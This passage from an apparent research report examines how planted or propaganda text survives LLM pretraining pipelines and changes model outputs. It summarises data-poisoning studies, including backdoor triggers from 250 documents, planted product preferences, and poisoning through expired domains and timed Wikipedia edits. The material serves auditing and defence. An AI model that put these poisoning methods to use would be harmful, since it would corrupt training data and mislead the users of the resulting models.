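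Deduplication can also hide where a text came from. Dolma 3 keeps the copy that Common Crawl captured most recently from each group of near-copies, and an arbitrary copy from each group of identical ones. An article that RT published and another site later copied might therefore survive only under the other site's address. An auditor who searched the corpus for RT's domain would then miss it.

### From upvotes to writing style

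After applying the rules, a developer still has far more text than it wants, much of it dull or useless. Nobody can read billions of pages, so developers have looked for a substitute for human judgment. For GPT-2 in 2019, OpenAI used Reddit, a discussion site where users vote on each other's posts. The training corpus, WebText, contained pages linked from posts with a score of at least 3. The method resembled PageRank, which treats links as votes, except that Reddit users did the voting.

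OpenAI did not release WebText, but *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?* (Gururangan, Card and colleagues, 2022) examines an open replica. One per cent of the replica's 311,000 domains supplied 75% of its documents, and the BBC and the Guardian supplied the most.

For GPT-3, OpenAI trained a classifier, a small model that sorts text into categories, to distinguish WebText, Wikipedia and books from random Common Crawl pages. OpenAI then used it to select more pages from the crawl. Unlike the pages in WebText, these did not need votes. They only had to resemble text from those three sources, which a false article can do even if nobody has read it.

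Gururangan and colleagues built a replica of this filter and tested whether its scores tracked factual reliability. They collected about 9,900 articles from news outlets that fact-checkers rated highly and 7,700 from outlets with low ratings, and found no significant difference between the two sets of scores. With samples of that size, their reported p-value of 0.085 implies that the shares of the two groups passing the filter would differ by at most about 2 percentage points at any cut-off.

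The experiment shows that the filter would have been almost useless for keeping out unreliable outlets. It does not directly compare true articles with false ones, because the ratings describe outlets, not articles, and an unreliable outlet also publishes true stories.

Topic and style mattered much more. Among opinion pieces in American high-school newspapers, those about Donald Trump and the presidential election scored 35 percentage points higher than those about food. Doubling an article's length raised its score by 9 points, while using words such as "I" and "you" lowered it by 5. A long, impersonal article about an election would benefit from all three effects, whether or not it was true.

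### What current classifiers learn

Many newer classifiers learn from different examples. Li, Fang and colleagues tested several sets of examples with fastText, a simple program that scores a document from the words and word pairs in it. The best set combined OpenHermes 2.5, a collection of machine-written instructions and answers, with popular posts from Explain Like I'm Five, a Reddit forum for simple explanations. The negative examples were ordinary web pages. A model trained on the top-scoring 10% of documents scored 41.0 on a group of standard tests, where 0 is random guessing and 100 is perfect. When the classifier instead learned from examples like those OpenAI used for GPT-3, the model scored 37.5.

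The same project tried PageRank as a filter. In a comparison using smaller models, keeping the top 20% of pages by PageRank gave a score of 26.1, compared with 27.5 without any such filter and 30.2 with the fastText classifier. Links seem to be as poor a guide to good training text in filtering as they were in the simulated crawls.

The classifier largely picks up on format. *Predictive Data Selection* (2025) lists the words that most raise a document's score, including "Why", "Answer:" and "Question:". This preference can lower the scores of news articles. *Prior-based Noisy Text Data Filtering* (2025) describes a classifier, trained on the same kinds of examples, that gave many well-written, informative texts a zero probability of being high quality. It may have learned to treat the news article format as a sign of low quality.

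News style therefore helps a false article with a filter like GPT-3's and may hurt it with one like DCLM's. Neither effect depends on whether the article is true. When news style lowers a score, it does so for accurate and fabricated reports alike, and a false claim written as a question and answer scores higher. Gururangan and colleagues' test predates these classifiers, so it is not direct evidence about them. But a program that counts words and word pairs is unlikely to be much better at judging accuracy, because "the laboratory developed weapons" and "the laboratory did not develop weapons" use nearly the same words.

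FineWeb-Edu, FineWeb's educational subset, relies on a more capable judge. Penedo and colleagues had Meta's Llama 3 rate 460,000 pages from 0 to 5 for educational value, then trained a small model to imitate the ratings. Pages that scored at least 3 contained 1.3 trillion of FineWeb's 15 trillion tokens. A large model might detect a crude falsehood, but it was asked to rate how useful a page would be for teaching at school level. The selection also increased the share of pages on history, culture and politics, topics that much propaganda would cover.

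Developers have little reason to notice the difference, because they judge a filter by how well models trained on its output do on standard tests. On ARC, a set of school science questions, a model trained on FineWeb-Edu scored 57%, compared with 46% for one trained on FineWeb. Accurate school science in the training data helps a model on such tests, but a false account of a recent event in a small country would not lower its scores unless a test included a question about it.

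### Extra weight for high scores

Developers can give a text more weight by repeating it in training. Ettinger and colleagues removed copies from Dolma 3 and then put some back. Earlier research had suggested that pages with many copies tend to be slightly better, but the team repeated documents according to the score from their own classifier instead of the original number of copies. They trained the classifier on the two DCLM sources and two collections of chatbot conversations.

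They first sorted the documents into 24 topics, including politics, and ranked each document only against others on the same topic. Documents in the top 5% of a topic could appear up to seven times in the final corpus. If the classifier gives news style a low score, it lowers the scores of most political pages, so a false political article can still rank near the top.

An operation gains less from publishing many copies of an article when deduplication catches them. A hundred copies then count as one document, and that document's score determines how often it appears in training, so one well-written false article could outweigh thousands of badly written ones.

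Builders also give extra weight to whole sources. The final Dolma 3 mix contains about three times as much program code as the team collected, and four and a half times as many tokens of mathematical web pages, so the model trains on much of that text repeatedly. The mix includes only about two thirds of Wikipedia's text. Li, Fang and colleagues found that adding Wikipedia, books and similar sources improved corpora with weak filters but slightly worsened their best corpus. Adding trusted sources seems to help test scores less when the classifier is good, though it may still improve factual accuracy, which those tests hardly measure.

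### How often an inserted comment survives

In July 2026 a team from the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI estimated how often text that an outsider adds to someone else's page would pass all these steps. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, call their method HALFLIFE. They took pages from a December 2025 crawl, replaced real comments in the stored copies with text of their own and ran the pages through Dolma 3's filters. For a page picked at random from the crawl, the estimate is

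0.034 × 0.719 × 0.288 × 0.404 × 0.471 ≈ 0.0013

or 0.13%, about one page in 750.

The first factor is the share of pages on which the team detected comments, 3.4%. The second is the share of inserted comments that survived text extraction. The last three are the pass rates for the rules, the language filter and the quality classifier, each measured on the pages that passed the previous step. Together, 5.5% of pages passed these three steps. Deduplication did not change the result.

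The filters scored whole pages and could not judge a comment apart from the article above it. The inserted texts averaged fewer than 38 words, so the last three factors mostly measure the host pages. The language filter, for instance, removed 60% of the pages that reached it, because they were not in suitable English. Pages with their original comments passed at a rate of 7.2%, and the team found no significant effect from replacing those comments.

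Advertisements, which also put outsiders' text on other people's pages, do not get through. Graf and colleagues examined more than a million advertising slots in Common Crawl and found no text advertisements. Nearly 93% of the slots were empty placeholders, because the advertisement loads only when a browser runs the page's scripts. When the team loaded 10,000 pages in a browser that ran the scripts, most advertisements sat in separate frames that the extraction tool could not read, and the little readable text came from Google or stray code, not from advertisers. The study covered only automated advertising, not sponsored articles, which a publisher puts on the page as ordinary text.

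Some developers also have a language model rewrite web pages in cleaner prose before training. Graf and colleagues tested this step separately by asking GPT-4o mini to rephrase pages in the style of Wikipedia. Strings of random characters survived in 1.2% of the documents, while false or slanted claims that one company or product was better than another survived in 65.3%. Rewriting thus removed nearly all the random strings, which a later search could have caught, but kept most of the claims in new wording.

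The 0.13% estimate is probably too high for a real attempt. The first factor counts pages that show comments, and many of those do not let strangers post. In a separate count of 372,883 pages with comment systems, at most 23% had a form that anyone could use without an account. If that share holds for the pages in the main sample, the estimate falls to about 0.03%. Spam protection on the sites' servers would reduce it further. The simulation also started from pages Common Crawl had already captured, whereas a real comment would have to stay up until the crawler came back.

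Graf and colleagues tested only Dolma 3, and other pipelines could give higher or lower figures. They note that 0.13% is more than Wikipedia's share of the documents in Dolma 3, which is 0.067%. The comparison is loose because 0.13% is a share of crawled pages, while 0.067% is a share of what remained after filtering. Reaching 0.13% would also require an attempt on every page in the crawl. Inclusion does not by itself change a model's answers, and the team examined that question separately by training small models.

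### Records for a later audit

Ettinger and colleagues publish the number of documents that each of their rules removed, which is more than most developers do. But totals cannot tell an auditor what happened to a particular page. For that, a corpus builder needs a record for every document, including those it throws away:

| Step | What to record | What an auditor can learn |
|---|---|---|
| Text extraction | Address, crawl, date and tool version; which passages are readers' comments | Whether the text came from the publisher or from a visitor |
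| Blocklists and rules | The dated list, the thresholds and the first rule that each page failed | Whether the filters removed a suspect site or the crawler never collected it |
| Deduplication | A group number for each set of copies, with the address and date of every copy | Which sites carried the text, and which had it first |
| Quality classifier | The training examples, the version and each page's topic and score | Whether planted pages outscored reliable ones on the same topic |
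| Weighting | How many times each document appears in the final mix | How often the model met the text |
| Rewriting | The original text beside the new version | Where a reworded claim came from |

Dolma 3's software already gives every group of near-copies its own identifier during processing. The team releases the full pool of filtered text and the smaller mix it trained on, so an auditor can see which documents dropped out between the two. According to *OLMo* (2024), the builders of the first version of Dolma kept the documents from each source separate throughout.

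Gururangan and colleagues urged developers to document their criteria for selecting text and their reasons for using particular sources. Written criteria help an auditor judge a filter's design, and a record for each page shows what the filter did. With such records, DFRLab could have determined whether Meta's filters removed the "Reliable Russian News" pages.

The storage needed should not be prohibitive. Fifty bytes per document would hold a short identifier, a code for the step that removed the document and a few scores. For all 252.6 billion documents, that comes to about 13 terabytes, roughly a third the size of the text that remained in Dolma 3 after deduplication. The addresses and original text would take more space, but for pages from Common Crawl a builder can store a pointer to the public archive instead.

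## How repetition and named sources change what a model says

Filtering and weighting determine how often a model trains on a text, and each repetition usually makes the model learn it more firmly.

Training on a passage once changes a model's weights only slightly, and later training on other texts partly erases that change. If the passage appears again before the change is gone, the next adjustment adds to it. After enough repetitions, the opening of the passage makes each following word so probable that the model can reproduce the rest.

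### How recall grows with the number of copies

In *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models*, Carlini, Lee and colleagues (2022) measured how repetition in training data affects memorization in GPT-Neo, a family of open models trained on a public text collection called the Pile. They picked about 500,000 sequences, some of which occurred in the Pile hundreds of times. They gave each model all but the last 50 tokens of a sequence and counted how often it supplied those 50 exactly. The share of exact completions rose linearly with the logarithm of the number of copies, so going from 10 copies to 20 added about as many percentage points as going from 100 to 200.

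A tenfold increase in model size added 19 percentage points to the share of sequences recited. Longer prompts also helped. The largest model, with 6 billion parameters (weights), completed 33% of the sequences after a prompt of 50 tokens and 65% after one of 450. DFRLab's completion tests prompted Llama with the opening sentence of RT's article, and a model that fails to continue a text from one sentence may still be able to continue it from a page.

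A model can complete some sequences without having memorized them. GPT-2, which OpenAI had trained on different text, completed about 6% of the same sequences, mostly strings of numbers and stock phrases, while a GPT-Neo model of similar size completed 40%. An auditor who runs a completion test should also run it on a comparable model that cannot have seen the text, and count only the difference between the two results.

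Carlini and colleagues observed text that was already in the Pile, and text that people copy tends to differ from text they don't. Licences and legal notices, for example, are formulaic and easy to predict. To isolate the effect of copying, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (*Hubble*, 2025) trained models from scratch and randomly chose how many times each test passage would appear (0, 1, 4, 16, 64 or 256). They first removed matching documents from the rest of the corpus so that the counts would be accurate. The models had 1 or 8 billion parameters and were trained on 100 or 500 billion tokens.

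Recall again improved with more copies, and the larger model needed fewer of them. But the same number of copies produced weaker recall when the training corpus was larger. When Wei and colleagues inserted the passages only during the first quarter of training, the finished model had forgotten them. Inserting them only during the last quarter produced better recall than spreading the same copies over the whole run. A false story may therefore need fewer copies if it is in the data that a developer adds last than if it is in the data used at the start.

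The experiment also shows that a completion test can miss exposure to a text that shows up in the probabilities a model assigns to each word. In one of the 8-billion-parameter models, passages from Wikipedia became measurably more probable after four copies, but the model did not recite them measurably more often until there were 16. Auditors can read these probabilities in open models like Llama, but usually not in commercial chatbots.

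*Merlin* (2026), a paper on removing duplicate text, cites an earlier finding that near-copies add to memorisation at about 0.8 times the rate of exact copies. At that rate, ten lightly edited versions of a story that get past deduplication would add about as much to memorisation as eight exact copies.

### Reciting a text and using a fact

A model that can recite an article may still fail to use what the article says. Wei and colleagues tested this with invented biographies listing facts such as a person's birthplace, university and email address. Given most of a biography, the 8-billion-parameter model could pick out the missing details with close to 100% accuracy after just 16 copies, but it was much less accurate when given only the person's name. The model had learned the facts partly as a sequence and needed the earlier ones to find the later ones.

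Varied wording makes a fact easier to retrieve. Wei and colleagues also tried replacing the exact copies with paraphrases. At high numbers of repetitions, the 8-billion-parameter model trained on paraphrases did better than the one trained on exact copies when given only a name. *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026) reports a similar result for models that learned new facts in further training. Models trained on one repeated statement did worse on questions that required them to apply a fact, combine it with another or reason from a changed premise. Training on varied questions and restatements improved their answers to these questions, even when the training text contained no examples of that kind of reasoning.

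The benefit of paraphrasing is limited. In *Knowledge Acquisition During Pre-training?* (2026), repeating the same text stopped helping after about 20 exposures, and performance then fell sharply because the model had fitted the wording too closely. With nine paraphrases, performance kept improving until about 40 exposures. But paraphrasing helped only models with at least 7 billion parameters, and it slightly harmed a model with 1 billion. The benefit also depended on batch size, the number of texts the model processed before each update to its weights. With batches of 256, repeating the original worked nearly as well as paraphrasing for questions that required inference and slightly better for simple facts. Developers usually train large models with bigger batches, so the advantage of paraphrases in a real corpus may be smaller than these experiments suggest.

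Whether a model learns a fact depends on more than the number of times it is mentioned. *LMEnt* (2025), which introduces tools for tracing facts through training, found that models forgot some common facts and learned some rare ones. It suggests that timing and the way a text refers to its subject also matter.

An operation that plants content by republishing one article word for word leaves the clearest evidence in a completion test. An operation that publishes many different versions of a claim may affect the model's answers without leaving any text for it to recite. Testing for the second kind requires asking the model about the claim in several ways, including wordings that no planted page uses.

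### What each dose study changed

Researchers who plant text in training data can measure how much it takes to change a model. Their results seem to disagree by a factor of a thousand or more, largely because the researchers tried to change different things.

| Study | What the planted text was meant to change | Amount of planted text | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* | Output after a trigger phrase | 250 documents | Gibberish after the trigger at every model size; survival of realistic tuning untested |
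| Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024), in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* | Output after a trigger phrase | 0.001% of training tokens | Gibberish after the trigger, even after tuning |
| Zhang and colleagues | Preferences between products; answers to factual comparisons | 0.1% of training tokens, the only amount they tried | A bias toward the planted answer, even after tuning |
| Alber and colleagues (2025), in *Nature Medicine* | Medical statements | 0.001% of the training data | 4.8% more harmful completions |
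| Graf and colleagues | Preferences between companies or products | 0.001%, 0.01% and 0.1% of training tokens | A shift of 3 to 21 percentage points before tuning and 1 to 7 after |

Souly and colleagues trained 72 models of between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, using more text for the larger models, as is usual. They planted documents containing a trigger phrase followed by random text, to create a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when the trigger does. The models did not learn the backdoor from 100 planted documents, but all of them learned it from 250, even though these made up only 0.00016% of the largest model's training text. Previous researchers had assumed that an attacker needed a fixed percentage of the data, which would be an enormous amount of text for a large model.

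This seems to conflict with Wei and colleagues' finding that a larger corpus weakens a model's memory of text repeated a fixed number of times. The difference may be because a trigger is much easier to learn than a passage. All 250 documents teach the same simple association, and no other document in the corpus contains the trigger. To recite a passage, the model has to store many details in order. The 250 documents may therefore have been enough for such a simple task at every corpus size that Souly and colleagues tried.

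A false claim about the world is a different case because it has no trigger, it must change answers to ordinary questions, and the corpus may contain a good deal of text that contradicts it. Souly and colleagues did not test such claims, so their threshold of 250 documents cannot be used to estimate how many articles it would take to make a model repeat one.

Zhang and colleagues tested false claims by training models of 604 million to 7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens each, including planted conversations. These conversations favoured one product over a competitor or gave the wrong answer to a factual comparison, such as whether a hippopotamus is heavier than an elephant. The researchers then tuned the models as assistants, first on example answers and then on pairs of better and worse answers. When asked new questions comparing the same products or things, the tuned models still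 gave the planted answer a higher probability more often than models trained without the planted conversations did.

The planted text was 0.1% of the data, or 100 million tokens, which is far more than 250 documents. It was also very repetitive, because Zhang and colleagues wrote only 40 training questions for each of 100 pairs. Even if one model was trained on all of them, with 100 tokens per exchange, each would have appeared about 250 times. The researchers tried smaller amounts only for the gibberish trigger, which still worked after tuning when the planted text was 0.001% of the data. People who cite 0.001% as the amount needed to plant a false belief are applying it to something Zhang and colleagues did not measure.

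*Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (2025), a summary on the US government patient-safety site AHRQ PSNet, describes how Alber and colleagues implanted false medical information in a popular training dataset. The false information made up 0.001% of the data. *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* reports that harmful completions in response to adversarial prompts rose by 4.8%, while scores on standard language tests stayed the same. The effect is modest, and because the prompts were meant to provoke errors, it does not show how often ordinary patients would see false advice. The unchanged test scores matter more to an auditor, because they show that a model can pass the usual tests and still have absorbed false claims on one subject.

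### Preferences before and after tuning

The most detailed figures on dose come from Graf and colleagues, who trained models of five sizes after estimating how often planted comments reach a corpus. They wrote exchanges that favoured Citroën over Renault, Boeing over Airbus or Pfizer over Moderna, used 40 for each pair in training and kept 20 for testing. The score is how often a model gives the favoured name a higher probability than its rival in otherwise identical sentences. Clean models scored between 51% and 57%. The table gives the change from a clean model of the same size, in percentage points:

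| Parameters | 0.001% planted: before / after tuning | 0.01% planted: before / after tuning | 0.1% planted: before / after tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | +3.0 / +1.8 | +9.5 / +5.5 | +18.6 / +7.4 |
| 150 million | +4.7 / +3.1 | +16.0 / +5.3 | +20.1 / +5.6 |
| 260 million | +6.5 / +4.2 | +15.1 / +2.9 | +19.6 / +4.9 |
| 709 million | +11.1 / +1.5 | +17.6 / +2.7 | +20.7 / +0.9 |
| 1.3 billion | +11.2 / +2.3 | +18.7 / +3.3 | +19.0 / +2.6 |

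At the lowest rate, the shift before tuning seems to grow with model size. But each model trained on about 40 tokens per parameter, so at any given percentage the larger models' training data also contained more planted text. At 0.001%, it contained about 26,000 planted tokens for the smallest model and 520,000 for the largest.

Before tuning, the amount of planted text seems to matter more than its share of the corpus, for preferences as well as for triggers. The 65-million-parameter model at 0.01% and the 709-million-parameter model at 0.001% were both trained on between 260,000 and 285,000 planted tokens, and their preferences shifted by 9.5 and 11.1 points, despite the tenfold difference in percentage. With ten times as much planted text, the same models shifted by 18.6 and 17.6 points. The shift levels off at about 20 points once the planted text reaches a few million tokens.

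In the trigger experiment, Souly and colleagues' 250 documents, which contained about 420,000 tokens, were enough to make a model of 13 billion parameters produce gibberish when it saw the trigger. As a rough comparison, a slightly larger amount of planted text raised the preference for a company in Graf and colleagues' largest model from 52.5% to 63.7% before tuning. After tuning, the preference was 53.6%, compared with 51.3% in a clean model.

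Tuning removed more of the effect in larger models. At the highest rate, the smallest model kept about 40% of its shift and the two largest kept less than 15%. The remaining differences in the large models are too small to support firm conclusions, since each pair had only 20 test questions and more planted text did not reliably produce a larger shift. When Graf and colleagues left out the labels that made the planted text look like a conversation, the effect in the largest model disappeared after tuning (−0.3 points). Real propaganda rarely looks like a conversation with a chatbot, so this test is probably their closest to an ordinary web page.

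Zhang and colleagues, however, found that planted preferences persisted in models of up to 7 billion parameters. They trained their models on about twice as much planted text as the largest amount in Graf and colleagues' study and used different tuning data, so it is unclear which difference explains the result. Part of the drop that Graf and colleagues measured could also come from the change of format, because they questioned the base models in the format of the planted text and the tuned models in a chat format. A preference that does not show in one format may still show in another. Both studies used models much smaller than those behind current chatbots, and a trend across five small models is weak evidence about a model hundreds of times larger.

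Tuning reliably removes some planted behaviour. Zhang and colleagues also tried to plant a trigger that would make a model comply with harmful requests, and ordinary safety tuning overwrote it. Safety tuning trains a model directly to refuse such requests, but it would rarely include a comparison of two printers or two rivers.

### When the false claim has competition

In the studies of product preferences, little of the clean text would have directly contradicted the planted text, since few web pages compare, for example, Citroën's roadside assistance with Renault's. *Layer of Truth* (Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka, 2025) tested the opposite situation, in which the training text contains both true and false statements about the same fact.

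They took Qwen2.5 models of 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, which had already completed their main training, and trained them further on statements about 52 subjects. The facts were simple ones, such as the fastest animal (the cheetah) or the capital of France. Each had one false alternative, and the statements came in several styles, including news, forum posts and encyclopedia entries. Churina and colleagues varied the share of statements that gave the false answer:

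| Share of statements that were false | Share of answers that gave the false version |
|---|---|
| 10% | 5–9% |
| 50% | 27–33% |
| 90% or 100% | more than 55%, up to about 64% |

The percentages in the left-hand column are shares of the statements about those subjects, since the training text contained nothing else. They can't be compared with the 0.001% or 0.1% in the other studies, which are shares of a whole corpus. A false claim could make up a tiny fraction of a corpus and still be 90% of the text on its subject.

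A few hundred planted pages are a small minority of the text on a subject that reliable outlets have covered in thousands of articles. In a data void, where those outlets may have published only two, the same pages are nearly all the model has to learn from. Churina and colleagues' results suggest that planted pages are much more dangerous in a data void, although they tested only facts that the models already knew. An auditor can estimate the risk for a particular claim by searching the corpus for all text on the subject and calculating what share of it supports the claim.

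Concrete, common facts shifted more than specialised ones. Models tended to give the right answer for a long stretch of training and then switch rapidly, so a test that finds no effect midway through training does not rule one out at the end. The models mostly exchanged one definite answer for another. The share of unclear answers stayed at about 25–35% whatever the mix, so hesitation in a model's answers is not a useful sign of planted content.

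The switch to the false version was less complete in another language. When Churina and colleagues trained models in English and then asked them the same questions in Russian, the models gave fewer correct answers, but more of their wrong answers were unclear and fewer matched the false version. Asking in a second language could therefore help an auditor find a claim that a model learned from text in only one language.

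The false statements came at the end of these models' training, with no other text to dilute them. Wei and colleagues' results on timing and dilution indicate that both conditions favour the false version. The same number of statements scattered through a full corpus would probably have less effect. None of these dose studies used real propaganda, unlike Waight and colleagues' experiment on Chinese state media, which used 6,400 documents.

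### How a model could learn which sites are reliable

The discussion so far has counted every copy of a claim equally, whoever published it. A model could in principle give more weight to some publishers, because a site's name helps predict the text that follows it. For example, a plain factual statement is likely to follow "wikipedia.org", while a rumour is likely to follow the name of a gossip site. The model can learn these associations without labels for which sites are good, as long as the names appear with the text often enough in its training data.

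In *Physics of Language Models: Part 3.3*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2024) trained small models on invented biographies. When they mixed the biographies with a large amount of useless text, the models stored far fewer of the facts. Much of the loss disappeared when they put a domain name in front of each useful document, although nothing in the training data marked that domain as better than the rest. The models had learned to use the name to recognize documents containing facts that would come up again.

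Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025) applied the idea to real web text in *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, using a method they called MeCo. They put each page's address in front of its text for most of the training and left it out at the end, so that the finished model would also work without addresses. The model learned as much from less data. Users could then steer it by putting an address in the prompt. Adding "wikipedia.org" made harmful output less common, and adding "factquizmaster.com" improved its answers to general-knowledge questions. The second address was invented, so the model must have responded to the words in it. A false news site with a serious-sounding name might benefit in the same way.

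Neither experiment shows that a model believes a reliable source more than an unreliable one when the two disagree. Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2024) came closer in *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*. They fine-tuned models on definitions marked with one of two random tags, which stood in for sources. Only definitions with the first tag agreed with the questions and answers elsewhere in the data. When the models later trained on new definitions, those with the first tag influenced their answers more.

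If that also happens in full-scale training, a false article on a site with a long record of accuracy would do more damage than the same article on a new site. But the random tags were far cleaner signals than anything on the web, and most training text does not include the page's address because the extraction step keeps only the running text. A model therefore usually learns about a publisher only from names within articles, such as "according to Reuters" or a newspaper's own name in its opening line. These names also appear in articles that falsely cite a reliable source.

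### Which sources models favour in a prompt

The evidence is better on how models treat named sources when the conflicting claims are in the prompt, which is roughly the situation in live search. In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) tested 13 open models from the Qwen, OLMo, Llama and Gemma families, with 3 to 72 billion parameters.

Schuster and colleagues made up both the facts and the sources so that they could measure the effect of the source alone. They created 373 fictional people, places, organisations and other subjects, then changed one detail at a time, such as a date of birth or the location of a headquarters. This gave 7,440 pairs of equally plausible but conflicting descriptions. The sources were invented newspapers with typical names, invented government agencies, social media usernames and ordinary personal names. A model read both descriptions as tables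 and chose between answers A and B. It saw each pair in both orders, because many models favour an option based on its position.

Their measure compares the model's answer with and without the sources:

Source preference = P(A with sources) − P(A without sources)

P(A) is the probability the model assigns to answer A. Suppose P(A) is 50% when neither table names a source, and 70% when the source is a government agency for A and a social media user for B. The source preference is then 20 percentage points in favour of the agency.

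All 13 models favoured a claim with a source over one without. When both claims had sources, the models overall preferred government agencies, then newspapers, then individuals, with little difference between named people and social media users. Eleven of the models ranked both kinds of institution above both kinds of individual. The models also favoured newspapers with a larger circulation and social media accounts with more followers. Academic titles, age and gender had only weak effects.

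Most models chose an answer even when they could decline. Schuster and colleagues added the option "Can't be answered", which would have been a reasonable choice because nothing in the prompt showed which table was right. Nine of the 13 models gave this option an average probability of 20% or less, and 11 still ranked the sources in the same order.

Asking a model directly which of two sources is more credible is a poor substitute for this test. Schuster and colleagues did this for 15 kinds of comparison in each of the 13 models, or 195 cases. In 139 cases, the model stated the same preference it showed in its answers, but more strongly. In 38, it significantly favoured one source when asked directly and the other when answering a question.

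### Repetition outweighs the source

Schuster and colleagues then set a government agency against social media users and gave the users' claim some extra support. They did this in three ways, and the differences between them are the most informative part of the study:

| How the social media claim appeared | Average change in source preference | Claim that the models favoured |
|---|---|---|
| In two identical tables, each from a different user | 33.9 points | Social media |
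| In two identical tables, both from the same user | 30.0 points | Social media |
| In one table that named two users | 6.2 points | Government |

The models' answers changed when the same text appeared a second time, and one repetition was enough to overturn their usual preference for a government source. If the models had been counting independent sources, two users who shared one table would have had about as much influence as two users with a table each, and one user who repeated the same table would have gained nothing. The results were nearly the reverse. Text with no source also mostly beat text with a source if it appeared twice. Schuster and colleagues compare this effect of repetition with the illusory truth effect in people, who rate a statement as more accurate after hearing it again.

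Telling the models to assess each source and ignore simple repetition weakened the effect, but usually not enough to restore the original order.

Schuster and colleagues therefore tried further training on one of the smallest models, Gemma 3 with 4 billion parameters. They kept an unchanged copy as a teacher and trained a second copy, the student, on 1,500 conflicts. For each one, the student saw a version with no repetition and a version with one table repeated. The training penalised it for departing from the teacher's answer to the unrepeated version:

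Penalty = 0.2 × (difference on the unrepeated version) + 0.8 × (difference on the repeated version)

The first part keeps the model's existing source preferences in place. The second, larger part trains it to answer as if the repetition were not there. Schuster and colleagues used only newspapers and named people as sources in training, then tested the model with government agencies and social media users, on subjects not covered in this training.

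The training, combined with an instruction to consider credibility, reduced the effect of repetition by 79.2%, from 45.9 to 9.55 points, when a claim from a government source conflicted with a claim with no source. The model kept 72.5% of its original preference for the government source. When the conflicting claim came from social media users, the effect of repetition fell by 78.3%. These figures are averages over seven training runs of a single small model, so it is not yet known whether larger models would respond as well.

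The method makes a model more consistent with its existing preferences, which can be wrong. In a dispute between a government agency and a private individual, the trained model would still favor the agency even if the agency was lying, which is a serious limitation for content from state media.

A simpler measure for live search is to remove repeated text. Schuster and colleagues acknowledge that removing the repeated table would have solved the problem in these tests, but real pages overlap in more complicated ways, and discarding copies without regard to source would lose information about who published them. The version with one table and two names suggests that a search system could instead show a chatbot each passage once, with a list of the sites that carry it. Sites that copied the passage from one another should count as a single source, but the system would have to identify them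 separately.

### From the prompt to the training data

Schuster and colleagues' results apply best to chatbots that search the web, but the test was simpler than normal use. The models chose between two short answers in English without reasoning first, the claims were equally plausible, and no model could have known anything about the subject beforehand. A chatbot that knows the subject and works through the evidence step by step might behave differently.

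These results apply only partly to training. Since the agencies and newspapers were invented, the models can't have known them individually and must have learned a general preference for official-sounding names, possibly from web text, in which people cite governments and newspapers as authorities, or from later tuning. But a preference for such names when answering does not show that a model learned more from government pages than from forum posts during training.

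Repetition influences a model both in the prompt and in training, but through different mechanisms. In the prompt, the model has both copies of a repeated passage available when it answers, and the effect ends with the conversation. In training, repetition changes the weights, and the effect depends on the number of copies, their timing and the other text on the subject. One extra copy overturned a preference in a prompt, while the preferences Graf and colleagues planted in training needed hundreds of thousands of tokens to move by about ten points. An investigator who finds a chatbot repeating a planted claim should therefore first check how many of the pages it fetched contain the same text.

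## How false content borrows the standing of trusted sites

Established websites have more backlinks, a larger crawl allowance and a stronger reputation with readers than new ones, so people with a false story to spread look for ways to use them. Some take over the domain of a closed site. Others get reputable pages to link to them, invent institutes with impressive names, or place their text on platforms that accept it from almost anyone. Researchers have documented all of these methods but have rarely measured their effect on language models.

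### Taking over a lapsed domain

Domain names are leased, and when an owner stops paying, anyone can take over the name. The new owner inherits every link that other sites made to the old owner's site, and often some of its readers' trust.

Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, measured how exposed the datasets used to train image models were to someone buying expired domains. Two of these datasets, LAION-400M and COYO-700M, were lists of image addresses with captions, so developers had to download the pictures from the original sites and received whatever those sites were serving that day. In 2022, 0.71% of the images in LAION-400M and 1.51% of those in COYO-700M were on expired domains. At 2023 prices, $60 a year would have bought control of 0.01% of either dataset.

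The team bought six lapsed domains for each dataset it studied and logged the requests to see whether anyone still downloaded such lists. In six months it counted more than 800 downloads that it could have tampered with, although its servers answered every request with an error message. The team also simulated an attack on a private copy of LAION-400M. Replacing 1,000 images, or 0.00025% of the total, made a model trained on that copy mislabel the chosen picture in 60% of the cases tried.

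Nobody seems to have exploited the weakness. Carlini and colleagues searched two datasets for domains that had changed hands and now served different pictures. They found one, and its new owner was only showing advertisements. Changed content alone was weak evidence of tampering, because about 175 million images in LAION-400M no longer closely matched the originals, mostly for innocent reasons. A change of both owner and content is much rarer and worth checking.

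Common Crawl stores the text of each page at the time of the crawl, so the $60 figure does not apply to language models trained on it. Someone who buys a domain afterwards cannot alter the archived copies. A later crawl must collect any new text on the site, and that text must then pass the same filters as any other page. But the buyer inherits the domain's rank and crawl allowance, and keeps them for as long as the old links stay up.

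Carlini and colleagues' second finding, which does apply to text, is that a well-timed false edit to Wikipedia can end up in training data. Developers who train on Wikipedia generally use the complete copies, called dumps, that it publishes twice a month. Volunteers usually reverse vandalism within minutes, but if the copying software reaches an article before they do, the false version stays in that dump permanently. The software works through the articles in a regular order, so outsiders can partly predict when it will reach a given one.

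Carlini and colleagues estimated from 18 months of edit records, without making any edits themselves, that 6.5% of well-timed false edits to English Wikipedia would end up in a dump. They present this as the share of articles that someone could have poisoned, but add that edit limits and bans would probably prevent poisoning on that scale. The figure is therefore more useful as the chance that a single well-timed edit gets through. Of 35 other language editions, 22 were more exposed than English, and the highest estimate was 25.3%. Training corpora in those languages also tend to depend more on Wikipedia.

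Wikipedia keeps a public record of every edit, so an auditor can compare an article in a dump with its later history and look for text that editors soon removed. Wikipedia could also hold each dump back for a day and apply editors' corrections before releasing it. Carlini and colleagues estimate that editors reverse 50% of bad edits within five minutes and about 90% within a day.

Common Crawl can preserve a short-lived falsehood in the same way. If someone tampers with a page and its owner repairs it the next day, a copy made in between keeps the false text. Most websites have no public edit history to compare that copy with.

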